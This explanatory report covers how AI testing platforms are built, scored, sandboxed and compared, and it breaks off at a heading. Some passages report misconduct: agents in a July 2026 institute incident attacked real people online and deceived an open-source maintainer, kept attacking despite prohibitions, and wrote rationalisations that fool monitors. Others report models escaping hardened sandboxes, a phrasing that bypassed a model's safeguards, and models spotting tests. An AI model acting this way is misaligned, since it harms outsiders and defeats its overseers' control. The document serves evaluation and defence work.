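# Testing platforms for comparing AI systems: how they are built and what outside evaluation can show

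## What is a testing platform for AI systems, and what is it made of?

A testing platform is the software, machines, tasks and rules that people use to run AI systems, score what they do and compare the results. Universities, companies, non-profit groups and governments operate them. The simplest platforms send a model a list of questions and check the answers against a key. An agent is a model connected to tools, and it works on a task over many steps, such as opening files and running commands. A platform for agents must also give them a place to work and have a way to judge the results.

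### One test run from start to finish

Django, a free toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python, once had a bug that let through usernames ending in a line break. Its username check used a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches both at the end of a text and just before a final line break. The fix changed two lines of one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

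That bug is now a test item in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem starts from a real bug report or feature request (an "issue") that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair. It is not given the tests that will grade it or the human repair, which testers call the gold patch.

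Other test sets for agents have similar components. Each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench consists of a written instruction, a prepared computing environment, a set of tests and a worked solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The worked solution is important because it shows that the task can be solved and that the tests accept a correct answer.

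Platforms can differ even in which tasks they run, so two scores under the same name can come from slightly different lists of problems. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own results on the Django set, runs only 484 of the 500 problems, the ones it has validated on its own machines, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

Next the platform prepares the environment. For a coding task this is usually a container, an isolated part of a computer with its own files and software. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* describes how this works in Inspect, the open toolkit of Britain's AI Security Institute. Inspect starts a separate sandbox for every task, so that one attempt cannot interfere with another, then copies in the files the task needs and runs a setup script. The tester can cap processor time and memory. The container has no network connection unless the tester configures it differently.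 This matters for the Django bug because the fix is public, and an agent with a browser could look it up.

Small differences in the environment can change a result. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail on correct code, depending on the operating system or Python version. The environment can also change over time. A container recipe often names its base software by a label, which the publisher can later attach to a newer version. A tester who wants the identical environment next year therefore has to record an exact fingerprint of the base software.

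The model also needs a harness, a confusing term because it refers to two kinds of software. *Work Agents* (2026) defines an agent harness as software that manages the model's context, tool calls and flow of control, and an evaluation harness as software that sets up the task, records the run and checks the result. Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and SWE-agent are agent harnesses, while Inspect and Harbor are evaluation harnesses. "Harness" alone normally means the agent harness, also called a scaffold. Its prompts, tools, memory and retry rules all affect how well the model does. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so its scores from January and March of that year come from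 different set-ups.

Some platforms deliberately keep their components separate. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the task, the agent and the environment can each be replaced separately. A task is a small program with three functions: one declares what the task requires, one puts a virtual machine into a fixed starting state, and one scores the output between 0 and 1. The agent receives only the task description and some metadata. A tester can therefore compare models by replacing the model and leaving everything else unchanged.

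The model then reads the issue and requests a search of the code for the username check. The harness runs the search inside the container and returns the output. The model opens the file, edits the two lines, may run Django's existing tests, and stops. The main thing that varies at this stage is the budget, meaning the tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes), time, attempts and money the system may use. A two-line repair needs little of it, but long tasks need much more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

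The next part is the scorer. For the Django bug, it is a program that runs two sets of hidden tests and counts the attempt as a success only if every test passes. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass on a correct repair; here, they check that the software rejects a username with a trailing line break. The tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass after the repair, so they catch a repair that breaks something else.

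Other tasks need other scorers, which Anthropic divides into code, models and people. Code is fast and gives the same result each time, but it can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A model applying a written rubric handles open-ended work better, but testers have to calibrate it against human judgement, and human experts are slow and expensive. If a task has several scorers, the tester must also decide whether all of them have to pass or a weighted total is enough. The scorer needs to check what Anthropic calls the outcome, rather than the agent's own report. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, and in the Django example it is the contents of the file.

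Last, the platform stores the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the system wrote and did, and adds the verdicts up. On 500 tasks each one is worth 0.2 percentage points. But models do not behave identically from run to run, so testers often make several attempts per task, and then the method of adding up starts to matter. Let *p* be the chance of success on one attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. Then:

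- pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*;
- pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed, is *p*^*k*.

An agent with a 75% chance of success on each of three independent attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care about the first number, while a company whose agent deals with customers will care about the second.

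### The eight parts of a sandbox

In the Inspect documentation a sandbox is the container. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, use the word for something larger, the whole experiment around the system. They require a controlled environment with explicit means of isolating the system, watching it, stepping in and keeping evidence, and they write it as a list of eight parts:

*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*)

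The original example is a warehouse robot whose gripper handles a real load inside a guarded cell. A safety relay trips if the contact force gets too high. The same model fits the Django task fairly well.

| Part | What it is | In the Django task |
|---|---|---|
| *U*, system under test | What the experiment is about | The model and its harness |
| *E*, environment | The world the system acts in | The old Django code, with a particular version of Python |
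| *B*, boundary | What confines the system | The container wall, the missing network connection, the limits on memory and processor |
| *C*, controllable inputs | What the tester can set or disturb | The choice and wording of the issue, or a package removed on purpose |
| *M*, monitoring | What measures the run | A log of every command and reply, a count of tokens, the test results |
| *I*, intervention | What can stop or change the run | A time limit, or a person who can halt the container |
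| *A*, stored evidence | What survives for review | The transcript, the edited file, the test log, and the exact versions of model, harness and container |
| *R*, residual risk | What the controls leave open | A flaw in the container that lets a command out, or conditions the tester never tried |

Filling in the table requires decisions that a bare score hides, such as where *U* ends. If *U* includes the harness, the result describes the model and harness together. A platform that gives every model the same harness in effect makes the harness part of the apparatus. Its results can then show differences between models, but only under that harness.

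Stored evidence is the part testers can most easily neglect. Singh and colleagues point out that a complete record of the robot's contact forces may prove nothing about safety if the calibration file is missing. Similarly, a full transcript of a coding test shows readers what happened, but they cannot repeat the test without knowing which harness version produced it.

The eight parts also limit what anyone may conclude. Singh and colleagues treat every result as having the form "in this sandbox, under these assumptions, the system did this on these tasks". To assess a claim about real use, they grade each kind of evidence it depends on as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and the claim can be graded no higher than the lowest of these. They apply the rule to agents tested on WebArena, a set of self-hosted copies of web applications, and on ToolSandbox, which offers simulated tools. Such tests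 can produce strong records and be easy to repeat. They support the claim that the agent completed those tasks with those tools, but the claim that it is safe to use on real accounts is graded "absent", because nothing in the test showed that permission controls would hold there. The grades are judgements and the rule gives no probability of failure, but it prevents many easy successes from making up for a missing test.

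### Benchmark, testbed, sandbox, regulatory sandbox

People often use these four words loosely, sometimes for the same project. Singh and colleagues distinguish them by the boundary each kind of project sets and the evidence it produces.

| | Boundary | Typical evidence | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks, with a protocol and a metric | Scores, error analyses, leaderboards | Behaviour outside the protocol |
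| Testbed | A particular installation of hardware and software | Logs, configurations, measurements | That results hold on other equipment or workloads |
| Sandbox | Technical, physical, data, operational and governance limits combined | Traces, versions, faults, interventions, approvals | Anything outside the conditions it modelled, measured and contained |
| Regulatory sandbox | Legal and administrative rules for a supervised trial | Approvals, plans, reports, written guidance | That the system works or is safe |

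In the running example, the 500 problems with their hidden tests are the benchmark. The cluster of machines that runs them is a testbed. The contained, recorded experiment in which one model tries to fix the username bug is a sandbox.

A regulatory sandbox, unlike a technical one, is an arrangement between a firm and an authority, and it need not involve an isolated computer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs one, and the European Union's AI Act provides for supervised testing of AI systems under national or other competent authorities. A firm can come out with an approved plan, written guidance and an exit report, which are evidence about process. Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation for technical validation or certification. The mistake is easy to make because both kinds of sandbox share a name.

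### Who runs the test

How to interpret a Django run depends on who carried it out. Product testing has terms for this, which ISO/IEC's international standard *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines. First-party testing means testing by the product's provider, such as Anthropic running the username task on a Claude model before release. Second-party testing means testing by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank deciding which coding agent to license. Third-party testing means testing by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest, such as a university laboratory that neither built the model nor plans to buy it.

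Evaluators hired by a developer are hard to classify. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a consultant who acts for the developer and under its control is doing first-party work. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls contracted evaluation "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for people who work independently. The same hired firm can therefore be first-party in one document and second-party in another, and marketing material may well call it third-party. It is more useful to know who controlled the test and who could block publication than which label was used.

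Government bodies that test AI systems are also hard to classify. The standard counts consumer protection regulators and central purchasing offices among the organisations that represent users, which makes their tests second-party. But people writing about AI, including AI policy, more commonly describe a state institute that tests models as a third party. This fits the plain sense of a third-party evaluator as a person or body that tests a system it neither built nor is buying.

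Independence removes one reason to distrust a score. It does nothing for a bad test.

### Three ways a sound-looking score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. This definition comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. One problem in SWE-bench Verified lacks full construct validity. It asks the programmer to make a diagram tool read Python's type labels, but the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the request never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails, as OpenAI found when it audited the set, so the problem partly measures the ability to guess a name.

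External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the test. A patch can pass every hidden test and still be rejected by the project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the non-profit evaluator METR, four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed human patches that had already been merged, and accepted only 68% of them, because maintainers are inconsistent. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. METR does not treat this gap as a fixed limit on ability, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism. The gap is a reason not to assume that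 an agent that passes 60% of the benchmark would resolve 60% of real issues.

Contamination is a model's exposure to the questions or answers, in training or during the test. It makes the Django username bug a poor test item. When OpenAI asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, for the task using only its identification number, the model reproduced the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change. If such a model passes the task, nobody can tell whether it found the bug or remembered it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and faulty tests. It recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken.

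### The main kinds of platform

Open toolkits such as Inspect and Harbor are free software that anyone can use to run tests on their own machines. Hosted leaderboards publish results from many systems side by side. One of these, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists each agent's accuracy and running cost; Princeton University's *About HAL* describes it as a third-party platform. On voting sites, visitors see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the site ranks the systems from a large number of these votes.

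In closed government testbeds, such as one at NIST, the American standards agency, the state controls the machines and often the tasks, and outsiders learn only what the agency publishes. By contrast, in its ARIA programme, NIST (2025) tests applications through an API, which lets it send inputs and read replies while the system stays with its owner. Procurement platforms let the staff of a public body or company try several vendors' systems in one place before deciding what to buy. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, these staff are second-party testers.

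## How are tests kept apart from the outside world, and what happens when they are not?

An agent that repairs the Django username check needs nothing from outside its container, so the tester loses little by cutting off its network access. But an agent that has to read online documentation, or attack a practice network with the tools a human attacker would download, needs some outside connection. That connection may also let it reach people who have no part in the test or find the answers. Testers set most of these limits before the first task starts, when they choose where each part of the test runs and what it can connect to.

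### The evaluation program stays outside

Inspect, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) testing toolkit, is a useful example of sandboxing, partly because many other evaluators use it. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute helped METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, adopt the sandboxing software for their own agent tests. Apollo gave up its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and told AISI that features such as the secure sandboxes would have taken it months to build.

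In Inspect, the model and the evaluation program stay outside the sandbox, which contains only the environment where the agent works. Inspect sends the model's commands into the sandbox and passes the output back. An agent can therefore wreck everything in the sandbox without affecting the program that runs the test and keeps the transcript.

METR makes the same separation in Hawk, its software for running Inspect tests on a cluster of machines. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the evaluation program as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted, and the credentials for calling the model stay on the trusted side. An agent that obtained them could call models outside the test, without a transcript of the calls or a budget to limit them. Hidden tests can be kept in a separate container with no network access. The agent's container cannot connect to it, but the evaluation program can still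 reach it through the cluster's control system to score the agent's work.

Testers can easily overlook gaps in this arrangement. UK AISI points out in the Inspect manual that a tool's own code runs in the main program, and only the work it hands to the sandbox runs inside the sandbox. A tester who cut off a container's network completely could still give the agent internet access by adding a custom tool that fetches web pages. Search tools that run on the model company's servers have the same effect, so METR's *Isolation Levels* advises testers to treat switching one on as granting network access. AISI also expects that agents may one day try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox, and when it released the toolkit in August 2025, it was still considering how to respond.

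### Tools, host and network

AISI's guidance classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts what the model can ask for, such as code execution. Host isolation keeps an agent from breaking out of the sandbox into the host machine. Network isolation controls which other systems the agent can reach, including the internet. Strict isolation on one axis does not make up for loose isolation on another. In the Django task, the agent may run any command, but only inside a container with no network access. A multiple-choice test hardly needs a sandbox, because the model has no tools to misuse.

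On the host axis, the main choice is between containers, clusters of containers and virtual machines, and the toolkit has a plugin for each. An ordinary container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything on that machine, including other people's tests. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds a barrier between the code and the host machine. gVisor, a compromise between the two, is a program that imitates a kernel so that the agent's requests never go directly to the real one.

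| Option | What separates the agent from the machine | Where it fits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker containers on one machine | Container settings; the kernel is shared | Ordinary coding tasks and small runs | Little effort, but one machine limits how many attempts can run at once |
| Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines | The same, unless the tester adds gVisor or small virtual machines | Large runs, and tasks with several simulated computers | Somebody has to operate the cluster and its network rules |
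| Virtual machines under Proxmox | A separate kernel | High-risk tests | Standard container recipes do not work, so the tester has to define the machines separately |
| Small virtual machines inside a cluster, such as Kata | A separate kernel | Untrusted code in large runs | No graphics chips, and some programs fail |

AISI's rule is that more capable models and higher-stakes tests need more secure sandboxes. The senior person responsible for the test and the technical leads choose the sandbox in each case.

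METR has measured some of the slowdown that stricter isolation causes. In the most locked-down setting for its Kata virtual machines, each program waits at startup until the system has recorded it. On half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another made about 35 starts a second, compared with about 410 in a Kata setting without the wait. With eight such loops running together, the rates were about 190 and 360, and with 64 there was no difference. Both settings use virtual machines, so the slowdown comes from the recording. It most affects work done in many short steps, such as building software piece by piece. If a task has a time limit, the slowdown leaves less time to do the work, which is one of several ways machine resources can change a score.

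Some tasks break under hardened isolation. Older 32-bit programs do not run on Kata, and on another kind of small virtual machine a web browser may fail because it cannot build its own internal sandbox. No hardened option in Hawk gives the agent a graphics chip, so a tester who needs one has to use an ordinary container for that part of the task. METR suggests compensating by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely or requiring human approval of the agent's actions. Otherwise, Hawk's strict level refuses to start a run that cannot have every control, which is inconvenient but better than starting a test with a control missing and no warning.

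Even a virtual machine may not contain a capable model. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of their containers. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the company's own test and training environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways of communicating between supposedly isolated tasks. Testers running models this capable should probably assume that any single barrier can fail.

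### Hundreds of attempts at once

Each attempt runs in its own fresh copy of the sandbox, so testers usually don't have to reset anything. Inspect deletes the container and its network when the task is finished, but a tester can keep the containers to look inside and find out why an agent failed. If someone interrupts the clean-up, some containers or networks may remain, and a separate command removes them.

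A folder shared with the host machine can undo these protections. If an agent can write to it, the agent may be able to change the settings from which later attempts start, including their privileges. Inspect therefore blocks writable shared folders unless the tester explicitly overrides the block. Copying the files into each container or making the shared folder read-only is safer.

Running many tests at once causes more mundane problems. By default, Inspect runs at most two Docker sandboxes at a time per processor. That is 32 on a machine with 16 processors, so 500 tasks of half an hour each would take around eight hours. A cluster with room for all of them would take half an hour, provided that the model's developer accepted so many simultaneous requests. Above about 30 containers, the tester has to enlarge Docker's pool of network addresses. Overloading the machine makes containers unstable,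 and evaluations then fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Running very many attempts together also leaves fewer of them logged if the run crashes halfway.

The attempts also must not interfere with each other. Hawk's network rules let containers in the same attempt connect to one another but not to containers in other attempts. However, all the containers normally reach the internet through the same public address, so a website that blocks one misbehaving agent would also block the rest. The other attempts would fail even though their agents had not misbehaved.

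### What an open network buys, and what it costs

Inspect turns off the sandbox's network access by default, but a tester can undo this by accident. A custom settings file replaces the one Inspect generates, including the line that turns the network off, and Docker allows outgoing connections by default. To keep the sandbox offline, the tester has to add that line to the custom file. In Hawk, the sandbox stays offline if the settings file does not mention the network.

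Testers can have good reasons to give a model internet access. AISI explains that many of its tests require outside services it does not control, because an agent may have to cope with hostile web pages, work with code repositories or use other companies' tools. Tests of hacking ability compare the model with a human attacker, who can use the whole internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is.

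But the internet also contains test answers, including the Django repair, and information about the testers can leak. In April 2026 the institute reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research. An agent with internet access may also interact with people who have not agreed to take part in a test.

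A tester can avoid some of this by copying the outside world, as WebArena does with its self-hosted web applications. No outsider is involved, and the model gets the same pages on every attempt. But building the copies takes work, and a capable model may recognise that they are copies and behave differently.

Another compromise is a list of permitted sites. Under Hawk's strict level, a proxy outside the sandbox lets the agent fetch material from listed sites but, by default, limits what it can send to them. It can download a code project from GitHub, for example, but cannot upload changes. METR acknowledges that the address in a page request can still carry information out, and that the tester has no control over what the site does with it. The list can also distort the score if the tester forgets a site that the task needs. Hawk does not report an error in that case, so the agent's connections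 fail and the result may look like a lack of ability.

### The incident of July 2026

AISI used an open network in July 2026 when it compared an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which an agent tries to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 runs on the two ranges, inside virtual machines.

In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended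 on human vigilance.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

As the institute stressed, the overwhelming majority of the 122 runs went as intended, but about one in five of the Mythos 5 runs did not. That figure is hard to interpret because the nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, which also left material on a public website that agents in later runs found and used. The virtual machines kept the runs apart on the institute's own computers, but one run could still affect later ones through the internet. This is a problem for measurement as well as safety, because the formulas for repeated attempts assume that one attempt does not help the next.

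The agents did all this without escaping the sandbox. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and, as a trusted tester, had switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse of their models. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack the institute's systems. Host isolation held, and strengthening it would have made no difference.

### Why the design allowed it

A misconfigured prompt was one of several contributing faults. In some runs, it led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The institute thinks models are more likely to overstep limits when a task is nearly impossible, but it does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had all the instructions they needed.

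AISI had opened the network so that agents could download tools, but it gave them more access than this required. A list of permitted download sites, with uploads blocked, might have been enough and might have stopped much of what happened. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

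Nobody was monitoring the runs live with a purpose-built tool. General security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, but the behaviour had been going on since 25 July. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

Finally, the prompt did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had not thought this instruction clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended.

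*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's follow-up study, gives some evidence on whether an instruction would have been enough. The researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 acted against the maintainer and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on to continue a long task. The edits added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The researchers then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it whether the attack was within scope.

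After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead of answering questions, it attacked in every observed sample, even with 16 edits. When a further section explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The prohibition helped a great deal, but that failure rate is far too high for it to be the only safeguard. The researchers note that a tester would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it may carry more weight than in a summary.

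Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it more often recognised a possible test of its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation. The simulation protected outsiders but made some of the behaviour harder to interpret.

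It is also still unclear how far Mythos 5 took the original targets to be part of the exercise. It often wrote that they were simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues judge many of its reasons to be invalid. One was that the maintainer's project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which real programmers' projects contain too. Anthropic has published its own analysis, and the institute is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR does not appear to have published a review by early December 2026.

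### What changed afterwards

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them. On 1 October it reported, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made all three and could resume most of its evaluation work. Teams now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of having it by default. The institute also added monitoring that follows a run as it happens and can flag or block actions outside the scope of the test. Finally, it reviewed how it designs its tests and their environments, including checks that an agent can solve a task by the intended route. The institute called this a first phase, and the account of its success comes from the institute itself.

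Live monitoring addresses the slow detection, but it may be weak if the monitor relies on the agent's written reasoning, because Mythos 5 tended to produce reasons why its actions were acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors, which checks transcripts after a run, would probably have missed the model's behaviour in a separate incident for this reason. Limits on the network do not depend on the agent's explanations, which may be why AISI (2026) insists that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

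Agents also left test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Anthropic case to a misconfiguration inside a third party's evaluation environment. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter approach than AISI's for its internal training and testing, using offline environments with several layers of isolation. This is easier for a developer running tasks it built itself than for an outside evaluator whose test depends on live services.

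The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026 for testers who do need a connection. The guidance covers tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or in which testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's safeguards, and recommends giving agents few permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. It also tells operators to rehearse the emergency shutdown.

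## How can systems be compared fairly when each works best in its own setup?

A tester comparing how well two models repair code has to run each one in a harness, either the same one for both or the one that suits each model best. With a shared harness, a difference between the scores must come from the models or from chance, but the harness may suit one model badly. Tailored harnesses bring out more of what each model can do, but the scores then compare two whole systems, and the tester can't tell how much of the difference is due to the model.

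Two Claude models tested on CORE-Bench Hard illustrate the problem. In each of the benchmark's 45 tasks, an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code. The figures below come from three pages of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL): the home page, Princeton University's *HAL*, and the pages on *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. CORE-Agent is a harness written for this benchmark, and Claude Code is Anthropic's own coding product.

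| | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% (23 tasks), $412 | 42.2% (19 tasks), $332 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% (19 tasks), $169 | 77.8% (35 tasks), $87 |

The newer model scores slightly lower than the older one, Opus 4.1, when both run in CORE-Agent, but it solves almost twice as many tasks when both run in Claude Code. Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, so neither harness is better for both models. A tester who ran both models in the same harness could therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which harness they picked.

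### Choosing the setup to fit the claim

In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI argues that the right harness depends on which of three kinds of claim the tester wants to make.

| Claim | Setup it needs | What the tester should report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, the budget, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
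| Comparison: system A does better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | The shared setup, its costs and its known limitations |
| Safeguard strength: the protections withstand a given attacker | The strongest credible attack for that attacker, including any custom harness | The attack strategy, the safeguards that were switched on, and the effort allowed |

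When a test is meant to show what a model can do, a weak harness causes measurement error. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier work so that a long task still fits into the amount of text the model can handle at once. A harness without compaction would have understated the model's ability to attack networks. OpenAI wants testers to call a result a lower bound if the score is still rising when the budget runs out.

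Safeguard tests can go wrong for a similar reason. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protections, its experts found a way of phrasing requests that bypassed them on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted this phrasing into every turn of a long task. A test of single prompts alone might not have shown how well the attack worked over many steps. But OpenAI warns that giving the attacker an unrealistically large budget overstates the danger.

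For comparisons, the playbook recommends keeping the setup fixed, and it cites METR's "time horizon" as a good example. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. METR uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of harnesses for all the estimates it publishes together. When it added tasks and moved from its old software, Vivaria, to Inspect, it announced the change and retested models in the new setup. If it had tested only new models in Inspect, readers could have mistaken an effect of the software for progress in AI.

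OpenAI concedes that each pairing of task and system would ideally have a custom harness, which is impractical. For coding, it suggests its own open-source Codex program as a possible shared harness. That is convenient, but a harness built by one competitor is an odd choice for a neutral comparison, and the Claude results above suggest that it could affect the outcome.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science states in its guidance that scoring must always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every system. Testers may vary how they get answers out of each model, such as the prompt and the settings, if the purpose requires it. A model's poor results with an unsuitable prompt are little evidence of what it could do with a better one.

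CORE-Bench shows why the rule about scoring is needed. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who submitted the Claude Code harness to HAL, pointed out grading errors in the benchmark. Correcting them by hand raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 77.8% to 95.5%, and the HAL team then declared the benchmark solved. This is the only hand-corrected score among the top three systems on the home page. It may be the more accurate measure of what the system can do, but it can't be compared fairly with the other systems' automatic scores.

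Tailoring can also mislead, because a tester who tries twenty prompts and keeps the best may have found one that happens to suit these questions. The network therefore tells testers to adjust their setup on one part of the tasks and report results only from another. It suggests starting with two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though a tester with very many items can tune on a smaller share. With 200 tasks, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the final comparison, so the harness suits the model better but the result is much noisier. The comparison also partly measures the tester's effort if one model gets a week of tuning and its rival gets an afternoon.

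### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found few published results that allowed a controlled comparison of agents. Only two of the nine benchmarks they chose had ever been run with the same agent harness on four or more of the models they wanted to compare. They therefore systematically varied the model, the agent harness and the benchmark.

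HAL's evaluation harness accepts almost any agent. The agent only has to provide one Python function that takes a task and returns a response. The harness runs the attempts on hundreds of virtual machines at once, records every call to a model, and adds up the cost. This cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. It also removed some sources of accidental unfairness, such as agent programs written for one company's models that broke or failed silently with another's.

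The researchers ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering web navigation, coding, scientific research and customer service. The total cost was about $40,000, or less than two dollars an attempt. An evaluation on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one on Online Mind2Web, where agents operate live websites, cost over $450. The researchers estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, so they tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 there instead, which left a gap in the leaderboard.

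Online Mind2Web also produced the clearest evidence against using a single shared harness. The team ran the benchmark with two harnesses, Browser-Use and SeeAct. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so making either one the standard would have given one company's models an advantage.

Kapoor and colleagues also report that SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 on this benchmark and Browser-Use with Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, though their scores were only about two points apart. They present this as evidence of how much the harness matters. But the two systems also use different models at different prices, so the ninefold gap can't be attributed to the harness alone.

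The team ran a cleaner test with a "generalist" harness it had built to work across several benchmarks, comparing the same models in it and in harnesses specialised for one benchmark. Models scored higher in the specialised harness in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. A tester can use one harness for everything, but most models will score lower in it.

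Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. The team compared a higher and a lower setting in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's abstract reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which may not hold if some of the 21 were ties. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 tokens. The result is a good reason to test the setting instead of assuming that more reasoning is better, but it doesn't establish a general law about reasoning.

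The leaderboard plots each system's accuracy against its cost and draws a frontier. A system is on the frontier if no other system, or mixture of systems, gives more accuracy for the same money. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of nine benchmarks. The most accurate system is always on the frontier, so the most expensive model was not the most accurate on the other eight.

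Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google model, was on the frontier in seven of the nine, but this is weak evidence that it performs well. The plot includes the option of spending nothing and solving nothing, so the system with the most accuracy per dollar is always on the frontier, even if it fails most of its tasks. Buyers can use the frontier to rule out bad purchases, but not to choose among the systems that remain.

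### What the transcripts revealed

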